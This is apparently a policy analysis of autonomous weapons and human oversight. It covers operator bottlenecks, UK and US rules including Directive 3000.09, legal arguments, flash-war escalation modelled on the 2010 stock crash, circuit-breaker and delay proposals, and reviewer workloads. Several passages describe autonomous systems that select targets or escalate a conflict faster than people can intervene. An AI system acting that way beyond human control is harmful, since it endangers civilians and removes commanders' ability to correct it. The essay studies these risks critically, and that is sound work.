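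He may be right about some targets, and software doesn't get tired or frightened. But unlike one soldier's misreading of a scene, a flaw in targeting software can recur in every drone that runs it, and an enemy who discovers the flaw can build decoys to exploit it. Accurate software could also advise an operator, as Ramos wished it had in Afghanistan, without having the authority to fire. To justify removing the operator, supporters need to show that a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone.

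### The operator as a bottleneck

Hill and Gerras (2026), two US Army War College professors writing in a personal capacity, argue that this will happen in high-intensity war. They describe the Pentagon's usual view that people and machines perform better together than either does alone, because each has abilities the other lacks. They reply that even if people have special abilities, they may be unable to use them when decisions come too quickly.

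Their argument has three steps. First, more sensors, large numbers of autonomous drones and denser networks make the kill chain faster and more complicated. Second, the people who must approve decisions cannot slow the pace of events, so decisions pile up. By the time they answer, the recommendation may be out of date, and the parts of the operation that depended on it also fall behind. Third, the people under pressure improvise. Hill and Gerras compare them to the women in an episode of *I Love Lucy* who wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, the women eat the chocolates or hide them in their clothes, and the supervisor, who sees no unwrapped chocolates, orders the belt to go faster.

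Military approvers might improvise by approving many recommendations as a bundle, which in practice puts the human on the loop while the military still says "in the loop." Others might accept whatever the software recommends, or change the settings without permission so that it makes more decisions by itself. Hill and Gerras expect each of these habits to cause failures elsewhere in the system. They think that AI able to make lethal decisions without human intervention is probably inevitable, and that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person with an AI adviser.

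Hill and Gerras's main real-world example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer who used it recalled spending twenty seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human." This is good evidence that approval can become a formality, but much weaker evidence that the speed of war makes this unavoidable. Another officer spoke of 36,000 more targets waiting. Unlike a force under missile attack, commanders facing this backlog could have approved fewer targets or spent longer on each. The argument works best when the enemy sets the pace, as in missile defense, but Hill and Gerras extend it to high-intensity war in general.

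Advocates of autonomy also weigh the harm from a late strike more carefully than the harm from a fast, mistaken one. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that small errors can grow into disasters in systems that are complex and tightly connected. Removing the human approver would end the improvising, but the system would remain just as complex and tightly connected, and it would lose someone who might have noticed an error before it spread.

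Hill and Gerras make a stronger argument when they warn about an illusion of control. If an approver has no time to judge, a military that says it has a human in the loop is misleading the public and perhaps itself. The military can either give the approver more time or admit that the weapon is effectively autonomous.

### The British debate

Omand wants people on the loop, where they would supervise the drones without authorizing each strike. The software would apply moral rules that people had designed and could adjust. Some British officials would go further. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, defense ministers are re-examining the principle that people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that he always says there must be a human in the loop, but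 that Britain needs "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required." He argued that Britain's adversaries will not observe the same limits.

The written policy, published in 2022, is more flexible than that principle. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and engaging targets. A government could argue that, for a ship under missile attack, appropriate involvement means switching the defenses to automatic. Some officials want to go further and make human involvement optional, but the government has not publicly adopted that change. Luke Pollard, the defense readiness minister, recently told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement, as UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports.

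Carns's argument explains why Britain might want the option of removing people, but not when to use it. If ministers don't define the exceptional circumstances in advance, officers will have to decide during a battle, when the pressure to remove the person is greatest.

### May a state take people out of the loop?

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, and Carolyn Sharp, a law student there, argue that a machine may probably decide to attack without a human and still comply with the law of armed conflict. They read the law as requiring competent and reasonable analysis for an attack, but not as requiring a human to perform it. On that reading, a machine that distinguished soldiers from civilians and weighed proportionality well enough would satisfy the law. They also predict that a state will take people out of the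 loop if its survival depends on it, which is a separate question from whether doing so is lawful.

Opponents reply that the law places its duties, including the duty to take precautions, on people. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* stresses that planners must do everything feasible to ensure that the targets are military. Jensen and Sharp could answer that a planner meets this duty by choosing a reliable weapon and sending it to a suitable place. That answer is convincing for a missile defense at sea, but less so if a person could easily have checked the target through a working video link, because the planner then skipped a feasible check.

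Jensen and Sharp also say that the ICRC reads the law as requiring human input on lethal decisions, which would mean at least a human on the loop. The ICRC's September 2026 statement was milder, since it did not require direct control of the weapon. The two sides are therefore closer on the law than they first appear. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether software can do the analysis. Jensen and Sharp assume that states will have confirmed that it can before they use the weapons, and most of their argument depends on that assumption.

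Even so, they want every autonomous weapon to let a commander "reenter" the loop and override it, and they cite Petrov's handling of the false alarm. They argue that a commander who cannot at least turn a weapon off cannot be responsible when it goes wrong.

This safeguard needs a working link, enough time and a person willing to override the machine. Jamming cuts the link and machine speed takes away the time, and these are two of the main reasons for removing people. Jensen and Sharp themselves expect people to become less willing to intervene as the machines prove more accurate. They would hold people responsible for unjustified overrides that make things worse, though not for reasonable ones. They propose no matching penalty for failing to intervene, so an unsure operator may conclude that doing nothing is safer.

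### Which weapons need senior approval in the United States

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve many of them twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

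Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review, though not from ordinary testing and legal checks:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

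In both supervised groups, the weapon may select and engage only materiel (equipment, not people). The drone at the bridge would need senior approval if it chose which trucks to attack, but a ship's gun that shot down missiles while a sailor stood ready to stop it would not.

The directive does not explain why it treats local defense differently, but its conditions suggest the reasons. The enemy has already attacked, the weapon protects a known place, an operator can stop it, and a delay could kill the people it protects. An incoming missile is also easier to recognize than a fighter in a street. These reasons don't apply equally well to every exempt weapon, since a delay in defending an uncrewed boat would not kill anyone aboard. The word "materiel" also gives people limited protection, because a crewed aircraft counts as equipment even though there is a pilot inside.

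For weapons that do need review, the officials must verify the following:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow this |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to stay within the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for input | No separate item |
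| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Tests have covered these, and have shown that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly |
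| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the interface and switch functions on and off |
| AI | Plans follow the department's AI ethics principles | Use of the AI follows them too |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Nothing on this list requires that a person be able to stop each attack. The AI ethics principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior, but switching off a malfunctioning drone is different from aborting a particular strike in time. A modified weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

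It is hard to say how much of a barrier the review has been. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, and CSIS reported in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to obtain approval. CSIS took this as proof that the process was demanding, but it could also mean that no program had yet met the conditions for review, or that some had received waivers. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon declined to say whether any reviews had taken place, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also of no official statement ruling it out.

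### Targeting doctrine and the overdue revision

Two documents from 2026 point toward more autonomy. The first is the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without releasing it publicly. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from today's human-in-the-loop systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," which would put people on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the effects of their operations, whatever automated tools they use.

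When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine and this answer are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the answer describes the present. The official did not say which decisions are critical. Phalanx guns already select and engage targets by themselves, so the claim about targets is accurate only if the department does not count these guns as AI.

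In the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline has passed, and the latest version found is still the one from January 2023. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report on the September talks in Geneva, says officials were still revising the directive.

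The memorandum and the Geneva talks give some idea of what the new version may contain. In the memorandum, Trump wants the military to adopt AI faster, and to use only AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition, and the memorandum does not require approval of individual attacks. In Geneva, according to Adevărul, the United States and Russia pressed for changes that removed a provision requiring a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack.

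A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a rapid revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment (Gallego 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the revision treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. Otherwise, software might choose the targets while the missile counts as an ordinary guided weapon because it only flies to the coordinates it receives.

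Congress may write some of the rules itself. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defense bill would put the existing review process into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene in or end an engagement, and that the weapons record how they selected their targets. The bill would rule out many fully autonomous weapons if the means of intervening had to work even under jamming, but it would change much less if those means only had to exist in the design. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House version leaves more to the department, and final passage was uncertain when Liang wrote in the summer.

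Hegseth plans to bring the military's scattered drone programs under a new four-star headquarters, the US Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 1, 2027, as the target date for it to begin operating. The president can create the command under existing law, but some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to the National Law Review.

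The American approach depends heavily on testing and oversight before a weapon is used. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported weaknesses in that oversight. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials responsible for ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

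Staffing is a more general problem. The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February, and 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April, according to UA.News' *GAO*. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendation to address the shortage, but officials do not expect to fill the vacancies while the office is being reorganized. Liang notes that the administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds, although the Senate bill would give that office more to do.

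## The case for slowing autonomous weapons in an unstable crisis

A testing office cannot test an autonomous weapon against the enemy's because it does not have the enemy's software. The two sides' weapons may first meet in a crisis, at close range, each reacting to the other within seconds. Some authors fear that these reactions could start a war that neither government wanted. Several of them favor slowing or pausing the weapons so that people can find out what is happening before the fighting escalates.

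In an April 2015 Defense One article, *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argued that testing protects a system only against risks the testers know about. Surprises are especially likely when several autonomous systems interact at high speed. In the worst case, the result could be a "flash war," in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene. Scharre therefore wanted weapons that fail safely, with "human circuit breakers" to halt a system that starts to go wrong. He gave the example of a US Patriot air-defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its crew could walk up to it and disable it, but a crew far from its weapon would need a software kill switch, which would not work if the radio link were down or the software had stopped responding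 to commands.

A companion essay, Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), describes how two countries might reach a flash war through cyber defenses that retaliate automatically. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's software traces the intrusion and attacks A's networks, and A's software attacks back. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset limits, and the software extends its retaliation to new networks. The essay proposes keeping a person in the loop who can refuse the next step. Neither essay proposes slowing the machines themselves.

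Both essays borrow the term "circuit breaker" from stock exchanges, where it means a rule that automatically pauses trading when prices move too far. They also draw on the same event, as do most later proposals.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

By the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock indices had already fallen more than 4 percent since the previous day. They then dropped another 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones average fell nearly 1,000 points and $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. The fall of 9 or 10 percent that writers on autonomous weapons often describe as happening within minutes includes the slower losses from earlier in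 the day.

The crash began with a mutual fund's program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within milliseconds, took many of the contracts and quickly resold them. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. According to Defense One, the program sold in twenty minutes what would normally have taken five hours. Meanwhile, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that standing orders to buy shares in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

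In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), Duffy described to the Senate the last second before trading stopped. He chaired CME Group, which owns the exchange where E-Minis trade. Some traders had placed stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. A stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 pushed the price down to 1,060.25. That triggered more stop orders, which took the price to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts then took it to 1,056, where still more stop orders were waiting. Each sale followed a sensible rule that someone had chosen earlier, so the price could keep falling without anyone making a new decision.

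At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because the stop orders had moved the price six points, about half a percent. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match any. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had climbed to 1,097. Duffy had an obvious interest in praising his own company's software, but the regulators' report, which Mother Jones (2010) quoted, also found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices stabilized afterwards. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery began before the original cause had stopped.

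Pausing trading in single stocks worked badly that day. The New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in Accenture, a consulting company, at 2:46:10, but other trading venues had no matching rule, and Duffy believed that orders moved to them. Less than two minutes later, Accenture traded at one cent. The market-wide circuit breakers, which dated from the 1987 crash, never operated because the Dow fell just under 10 percent, and at that hour only a 20 percent fall would have halted trading.

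Regulators then tried to close these gaps. In June the SEC (2010) approved a rule requiring all exchanges to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent or more within five minutes. The rule first covered companies in the S&P 500, and in September the SEC (2010) extended it to those in the larger Russell 1000 index. A replacement, which the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* calls "Limit Up-Limit Down," followed in 2012. It keeps trades within a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Trading across the whole market now halts after a fall of 7 percent, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). These halts usually last 15 minutes, though the SEC explains that the largest falls end trading for the day.

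The comparison with war is useful but imperfect. Each of these rules measures a price that all traders can see, and the exchange can refuse to carry out a trade. During a pause, low prices also attract buyers, which helps the market recover. In a military crisis, a pause helps only if leaders use it to check their information or talk to the other side, which takes more than five seconds. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short even for markets after a major news event.

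### Later calls to slow down

In *Speed Kills* (2016), the German arms-control researchers Altmann and Sauer explain why software would be under pressure to react quickly. They imagine two swarms of armed drones close to each other in a severe crisis. Either swarm could destroy the other in the few seconds a missile takes to reach it, so each side's software would have to fire immediately or risk losing its weapons. This is a form of crisis instability, the pressure to strike early or respond without delay. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an unexpected maneuver or a software bug could then trigger a counterattack when there had been no attack.

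Altmann and Sauer conclude that when events threaten to get out of hand, "slow is good," but they ask for a ban. They argued in 2016 that states could still prevent these weapons because nobody had them yet, a claim that left out automatic missile defenses. That argument is weaker now that some drones in Ukraine pick their own targets under jamming. Unlike a rule about speed, a ban would now require armies to give up weapons they are using. But the swarm example also shows the main difficulty with slowing, since a swarm may be destroyed because it waited.

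Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes that stock exchanges have. Most proposals for similar fail-safes on the battlefield are from 2025 and 2026, and they differ a good deal in what they would slow.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025) make a moral argument. Deciding whether to take a life, and when to stop, is hard, and people can hesitate and reflect. A machine can run extra checks but cannot hesitate in this sense. The right they propose belongs to people, despite the title. They offer no technical design, and a timer in a drone would satisfy their argument only if somebody used the delay to think.

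Tshilidzi Marwala's *The Politics of Speed* (United Nations University, April 2026) is concerned with whether governments can keep up with AI. It describes two AI systems that confirm each other's predictions. One estimates a 70 percent chance that the adversary will attack and recommends a defensive posture. The adversary's system classifies this posture as preparation for an attack, and the first system then counts the adversary's response as confirmation of its estimate. Marwala recommends "deliberate friction," in which governments would monitor how fast their systems respond, add validation steps in areas such as nuclear command, limit how quickly models can retrain without human oversight, and put a person in or on the loop in key geopolitical situations. He does not say how long any of these steps should take, and putting a person on the loop would do little to slow a weapon.

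Anisha Mohammed, in the Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (April 2026), is more concerned with AI that advises commanders than with weapons that fire by themselves. Advisory systems present ranked options with high confidence, which can make a leader who wants to wait look incompetent. Mohammed suggests human review whenever a conflict reaches certain escalation thresholds, fixed delays for especially risky decisions, and independent teams that challenge the software's recommendations. She adds that these measures work only if political leaders are prepared to accept the disadvantages of being slower.

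### A circuit breaker for war

The most detailed design is in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, a US Army lieutenant colonel, Julian Gould, a mathematician, and Jesse Hamilton, who teaches military ethics at Oxford. They doubt that human oversight alone can stop an escalation. In 2010, they point out, human investors also sold in the panic and made the crash worse. A commander with a few minutes to respond to a warning that Russian tanks are crossing into NATO territory may simply follow the software's advice. Their circuit breaker therefore covers AI systems that advise commanders as well as autonomous weapons. It would work like this:

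1. The system measures how far and how fast a conflict is escalating. The number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use all count toward an "escalation metric."
2. The parties set a threshold for this metric in advance.
3. When the conflict crosses the threshold, the breaker activates in the autonomous weapons and advisory systems of every side, and temporarily pauses or scales back offensive action.
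4. Surveillance and reconnaissance continue, so that commanders can still see what the enemy is doing.
5. Commanders use the pause to reassess the situation.

The third step needs cooperation between enemies. Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge that no authority can halt everyone on a battlefield the way an exchange can halt all its traders. They propose an arms treaty requiring the breaker in all military AI systems, and cite the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. In the meantime, they want the Pentagon's AI office to simulate escalation and test different breakers. They concede that an aggressor might reach its goals while staying under the threshold. To counter this, they would make the metric sensitive to subtler aggression and let defenders respond in proportion, but they accept that defenders may still suffer short-term defeats.

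The three proposed measurements change too slowly to catch a flash war, and better weighting would not fix that. A country may need hours or days to send more troops or open another front, while two drone swarms could destroy each other in a minute without changing the number of fronts or the types of weapon. A breaker for such a war would have to measure something that changes just as fast, such as the number of attacks per minute. The three measurements are better suited to a conflict that grows over several days, when leaders already have time to intervene.

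The proposal also does not specify who takes the measurements. Both sides in a war hide their losses and movements, so their sensors would produce different values, and one side's breaker might activate while the other's did not. Brown, Gould and Hamilton do not define offensive action either. A missile fired at an approaching bomber could count as defense or as a new attack. The pause also appears not to cover weapons under direct human control. A side with plenty of ordinary artillery could keep shelling while both sides' drones were paused, much as Accenture's shares kept falling on the exchanges that had no pause.

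More basically, nobody has the job of ending the pause. Market halts end after a fixed time. If a military pause also ended automatically after, say, fifteen minutes, the weapons would resume attacking unless someone intervened, even if the leaders were still trying to reach each other. If it ended only on a commander's order, the weapons would stay paused until the order came, but each side would worry that the other was about to restart first. A treaty could require both governments to agree before either resumed, but a government that was losing could then extend the pause indefinitely. All three rules could work in principle, and each favors a different party.

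### What the five-second floor would do

A decision-time floor, a minimum wait before each attack, is a much simpler idea. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains in the group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that its five-second floor would cover attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships and vehicles.

The proposed minimum delay would apply in peacetime patrols, long wars and tense standoffs, not only in crises. Commanders could waive it, and would be likely to do so in a standoff, when officers most fear being slow. The proposal would leave the armed forces free to require longer delays where civilians are nearby, the target is ambiguous or an error would be hard to reverse. They could also require longer delays in unstable crises, but Viteznik does not suggest this.

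Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a weaker case for keeping the delay to not much more than five seconds than it does for having a minimum. It cites research in which soldiers became worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. Those soldiers were looking at old information, whereas an operator who watches live video for ten or twenty seconds before approving an attack keeps getting new information. The study is therefore a reason to keep the operator's information current during a delay, but it is little help in deciding how long the delay should be. The group is more convincing when it admits that a delay could lose the United States an advantage in tempo if China or Russia attacked at machine speed.

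### How much time slowing buys

A simple model makes the effect of a delay easier to see. Suppose that two forces react to each other in turn, and that each reaction multiplies the intensity of the fighting by a number *k*. Intensity could mean the number of shots in each exchange. If a reaction comes every *τ* seconds and leaders need *T* seconds to intervene, there is time for *T*/*τ* reactions before they do. By then the intensity has grown by a factor of

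*k*^(*T*/*τ*)

Suppose *k* is 1.2, so that each side answers with 20 percent more than it received, and leaders need 60 seconds. If the weapons react every 2 seconds, they react 30 times in that minute and the fighting becomes about 237 times as intense. If they react every 30 seconds, they react twice and it becomes 1.44 times as intense. These numbers are invented, but whenever *k* is above 1, the growth compounds with every reaction, so adding a few seconds to each reaction can greatly reduce the escalation.

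The table uses the same *k* and adds a case in which leaders need ten minutes, perhaps to call the other government.

| Seconds between reactions | Growth if leaders need 1 minute | Growth if leaders need 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 237-fold | So large that the weapons would run out first |
| 7 | 4.8-fold | About 6 million-fold |
| 30 | 1.44-fold | 38-fold |
| 300 | 1.04-fold | 1.44-fold |

The 7-second row shows the effect of adding a five-second minimum delay to weapons that otherwise react in 2 seconds, if both sides obeyed it. The delay would help a great deal if a local commander could stop the fighting within a minute, but it would be almost useless if the decision had to come from two capitals. To keep the fighting from more than doubling, the weapons would have to wait about 16 seconds between reactions in the first case and about 158 seconds in the second. In general, to keep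 growth below a factor *G*, the time between reactions must be at least *T* × ln *k* / ln *G*.

If only one side adds the five seconds, reaction times alternate between 7 and 2 seconds. Growth over a minute is then about 11-fold, still far below 237-fold. But this assumes that the faster side waits for a reply before firing again, which an attacker does not need to do.

Slowing buys time but leaves *k* unchanged. Defense One gives the harmless example of two Amazon sellers who used software in 2011 to set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. One program always charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other always charged 0.9983 times the first's. Each round therefore raised the prices by about 27 percent, and the book eventually cost more than $23.6 million. Starting from $100, reaching that price takes a little over 52 rounds. The price gets just as high at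 any speed if nobody looks, but at one round a day the sellers would have more than seven weeks to notice the mistake, while at one round a second they would have less than a minute.

The same is true of weapons. With 30 seconds between reactions, the fighting still becomes 237 times as intense after fifteen minutes if leaders do nothing. To lower *k*, a military has to change how its weapons respond, for example by forbidding them to return more fire than they received or to answer a single ambiguous shot.

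If *k* is below 1, each response is smaller than the one before and the exchange dies down. Slowing is then unnecessary and can do harm by prolonging the exchange. With *k* at 0.8 and a reaction every 2 seconds, the intensity falls to about 0.1 percent of its starting level within a minute. With a reaction every 30 seconds, it is still at 64 percent. The case for slowing therefore needs evidence that autonomous weapons push *k* above 1 and do so faster than leaders can respond.

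The effect of a software delay also depends on distance, because the time between reactions includes the flight of the missile or drone as well as the software's calculations. If a missile takes two minutes to arrive, a five-second delay changes very little. Software delays matter most for swarms at close range and for cyberattacks, which have almost no flight time.

### What should a military slow?

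Slowing an autonomous weapon can mean reducing its firing rate, adding a delay before each attack, limiting the area in which it may act, or changing how people approve attacks. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) offers a useful way to compare these measures through a weapon's "damage potential," the harm a faulty weapon could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how long a person takes to correct it, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. If every drone in a fleet runs the same software, they may all fail together, so a military has to add up their damage potential.

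Scharre compares a supervised weapon to a self-driving car with a steering wheel. The wheel gives a passenger only "the illusion of control" at highway speed in heavy traffic, but at low speed an attentive passenger can keep the car from hitting one pedestrian after another, even though they may not prevent the first accident.

A limit on the firing rate reduces the number of wrongful attacks a swarm can make before its commander stops it. Suppose a swarm starts to mistake buses for missile launchers, and its commander needs a minute to notice and call it back. A swarm that attacks every 2 seconds would attack thirty buses in that minute, but a limit of one attack every 30 seconds would reduce that to two. The limit would not give the commander time to prevent the first attack, because it only delays the ones that follow. It would also have to apply to the swarm as a whole, since fifty drones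 that each fire once every 30 seconds still make a hundred attacks a minute.

A delay before each attack gives a person time to consider it, but the time available for each decision shrinks as more attacks are pending. If ten drones find targets at the same moment and each starts a five-second countdown, a single operator has half a second per target. The operator must also be able to see the target from the start of the countdown.

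Restricting where the weapons can operate also gives people time. If two countries keep their armed drones 20 kilometers from a shared border, a drone that flies at 100 kilometers an hour needs twelve minutes to reach it. In that time officers can examine the radar picture and telephone their counterparts. Drones out of range of each other cannot react to each other, so the restriction can also lower *k*. Each country can check on radar whether the other's drones are staying back, which is not possible with a delay in their software. The method fails where forces are already mixed together, such as warships in a narrow strait.

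Switching from on-the-loop to in-the-loop control gives a person the most usable time before each attack, because the weapon waits as long as the person needs. It also limits the firing rate, since the drones can attack no faster than their operators approve. The military would miss some targets, and missile defenses would need an exemption. The gain disappears if operators approve whatever appears on the screen.

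Jamming could also block the switch. A drone hunting alone behind enemy lines may not receive the order to start asking for approval, and a crisis is a likely time for an enemy to jam radio links. A military could avoid this by making approval the default and requiring a fresh signal before a drone may attack without asking, so that a drone that lost contact would hold its fire.

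## Can human sign-off work at machine speed?

The eighty seconds that the ship's crew had in the earlier missile-attack example is a generous estimate. It assumes that the missile is fairly slow, that the ship's computers need no time to classify it, and that the crew can fire until impact.

Suppose instead that the radar detects the missile 20 kilometers away, and the ship has to fire before the missile comes within 2 kilometers. The missile covers those 18 kilometers in 60 seconds at 300 meters a second, or in 20 seconds at 900. If the ship's computers take 10 seconds to track and classify it, the officer who approves the shot has 50 seconds at the slower speed and 10 seconds at the faster one.

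| Missile speed | Time to cover 18 km | Left after 10 seconds of processing | Per missile if eight arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 60 seconds | 50 seconds | 6.25 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.25 seconds |

An officer with 50 seconds can check whether a friendly aircraft is due from that direction, but 1.25 seconds per missile is enough only to press the button, not to judge anything. Adding people helps only a little, since eight officers with one fast missile each would still have 10 seconds. Earlier detection helps more, because every additional 9 kilometers of radar range adds 10 seconds against the fast missiles.

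### How many targets can one person review?

When a military plans strikes on buildings and vehicles, the number of targets usually matters more than their speed. If software proposes 120 targets an hour, one person reviewing them all without breaks has 30 seconds for each. Four reviewers splitting the targets could spend two minutes on each.

A large strike total alone doesn't show whether people reviewed the targets carefully, because many reviewers can work in parallel. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, with the help of the targeting system Maven. One reviewer working around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each target, but twenty would have had almost half an hour. Planners had probably also chosen many of the targets before the war began. However, reviewers may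 have spent time on targets they rejected, and one strike may have needed several approvals. To judge how careful the review was, we would need to know at least how many people reviewed the targets and for how long.

AI can also reduce the number of reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research on a US Army corps that used Maven with only twenty people and performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a military uses the software to save staff, fewer people remain to share the reviewing.

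Ukraine's Avengers software can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera video, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, and people then validate the targets and assign munitions. At that rate, one person working around the clock would have about 50 seconds for each target. Ukraine can divide the work among more people, but its frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. The article warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they can no longer assess. This is plausible, but the article does not measure how often it happens in Ukraine.

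Extra reviewers can't help when Russian jamming cuts the link to a drone, though full autonomy is still rare in Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming drones in the air, does not wait for individual approval. Approving each interception during a mass attack could let more drones through, and a drone intercepted by mistake has no crew aboard.

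In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish time pressure inherent in a situation, such as a missile attack, from pressure that commanders create. According to press investigations they cite, AI raised the output of Israel's targeting division in the Gaza war from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. A person reviewing 100 targets in an eight-hour shift would have nearly five minutes for each, far more than the twenty seconds one Lavender user recalled spending.

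Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the controversial use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

### Why a veto can fail

A supervisor on the loop has to notice that a weapon is about to attack, judge correctly that the attack is wrong, and stop it in time. Suppose the chance of noticing is 0.7, the chance of then judging correctly is 0.6, and the chance of then acting in time is 0.5. The chance of stopping a wrongful attack is

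0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

The supervisor stops only 21 percent of wrongful attacks, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. Removing the deadline for pressing the button would raise this only to 42 percent, because the supervisor would still fail to notice some attacks and misjudge others. If each of the three steps succeeded 90 percent of the time, the supervisor would stop 73 percent.

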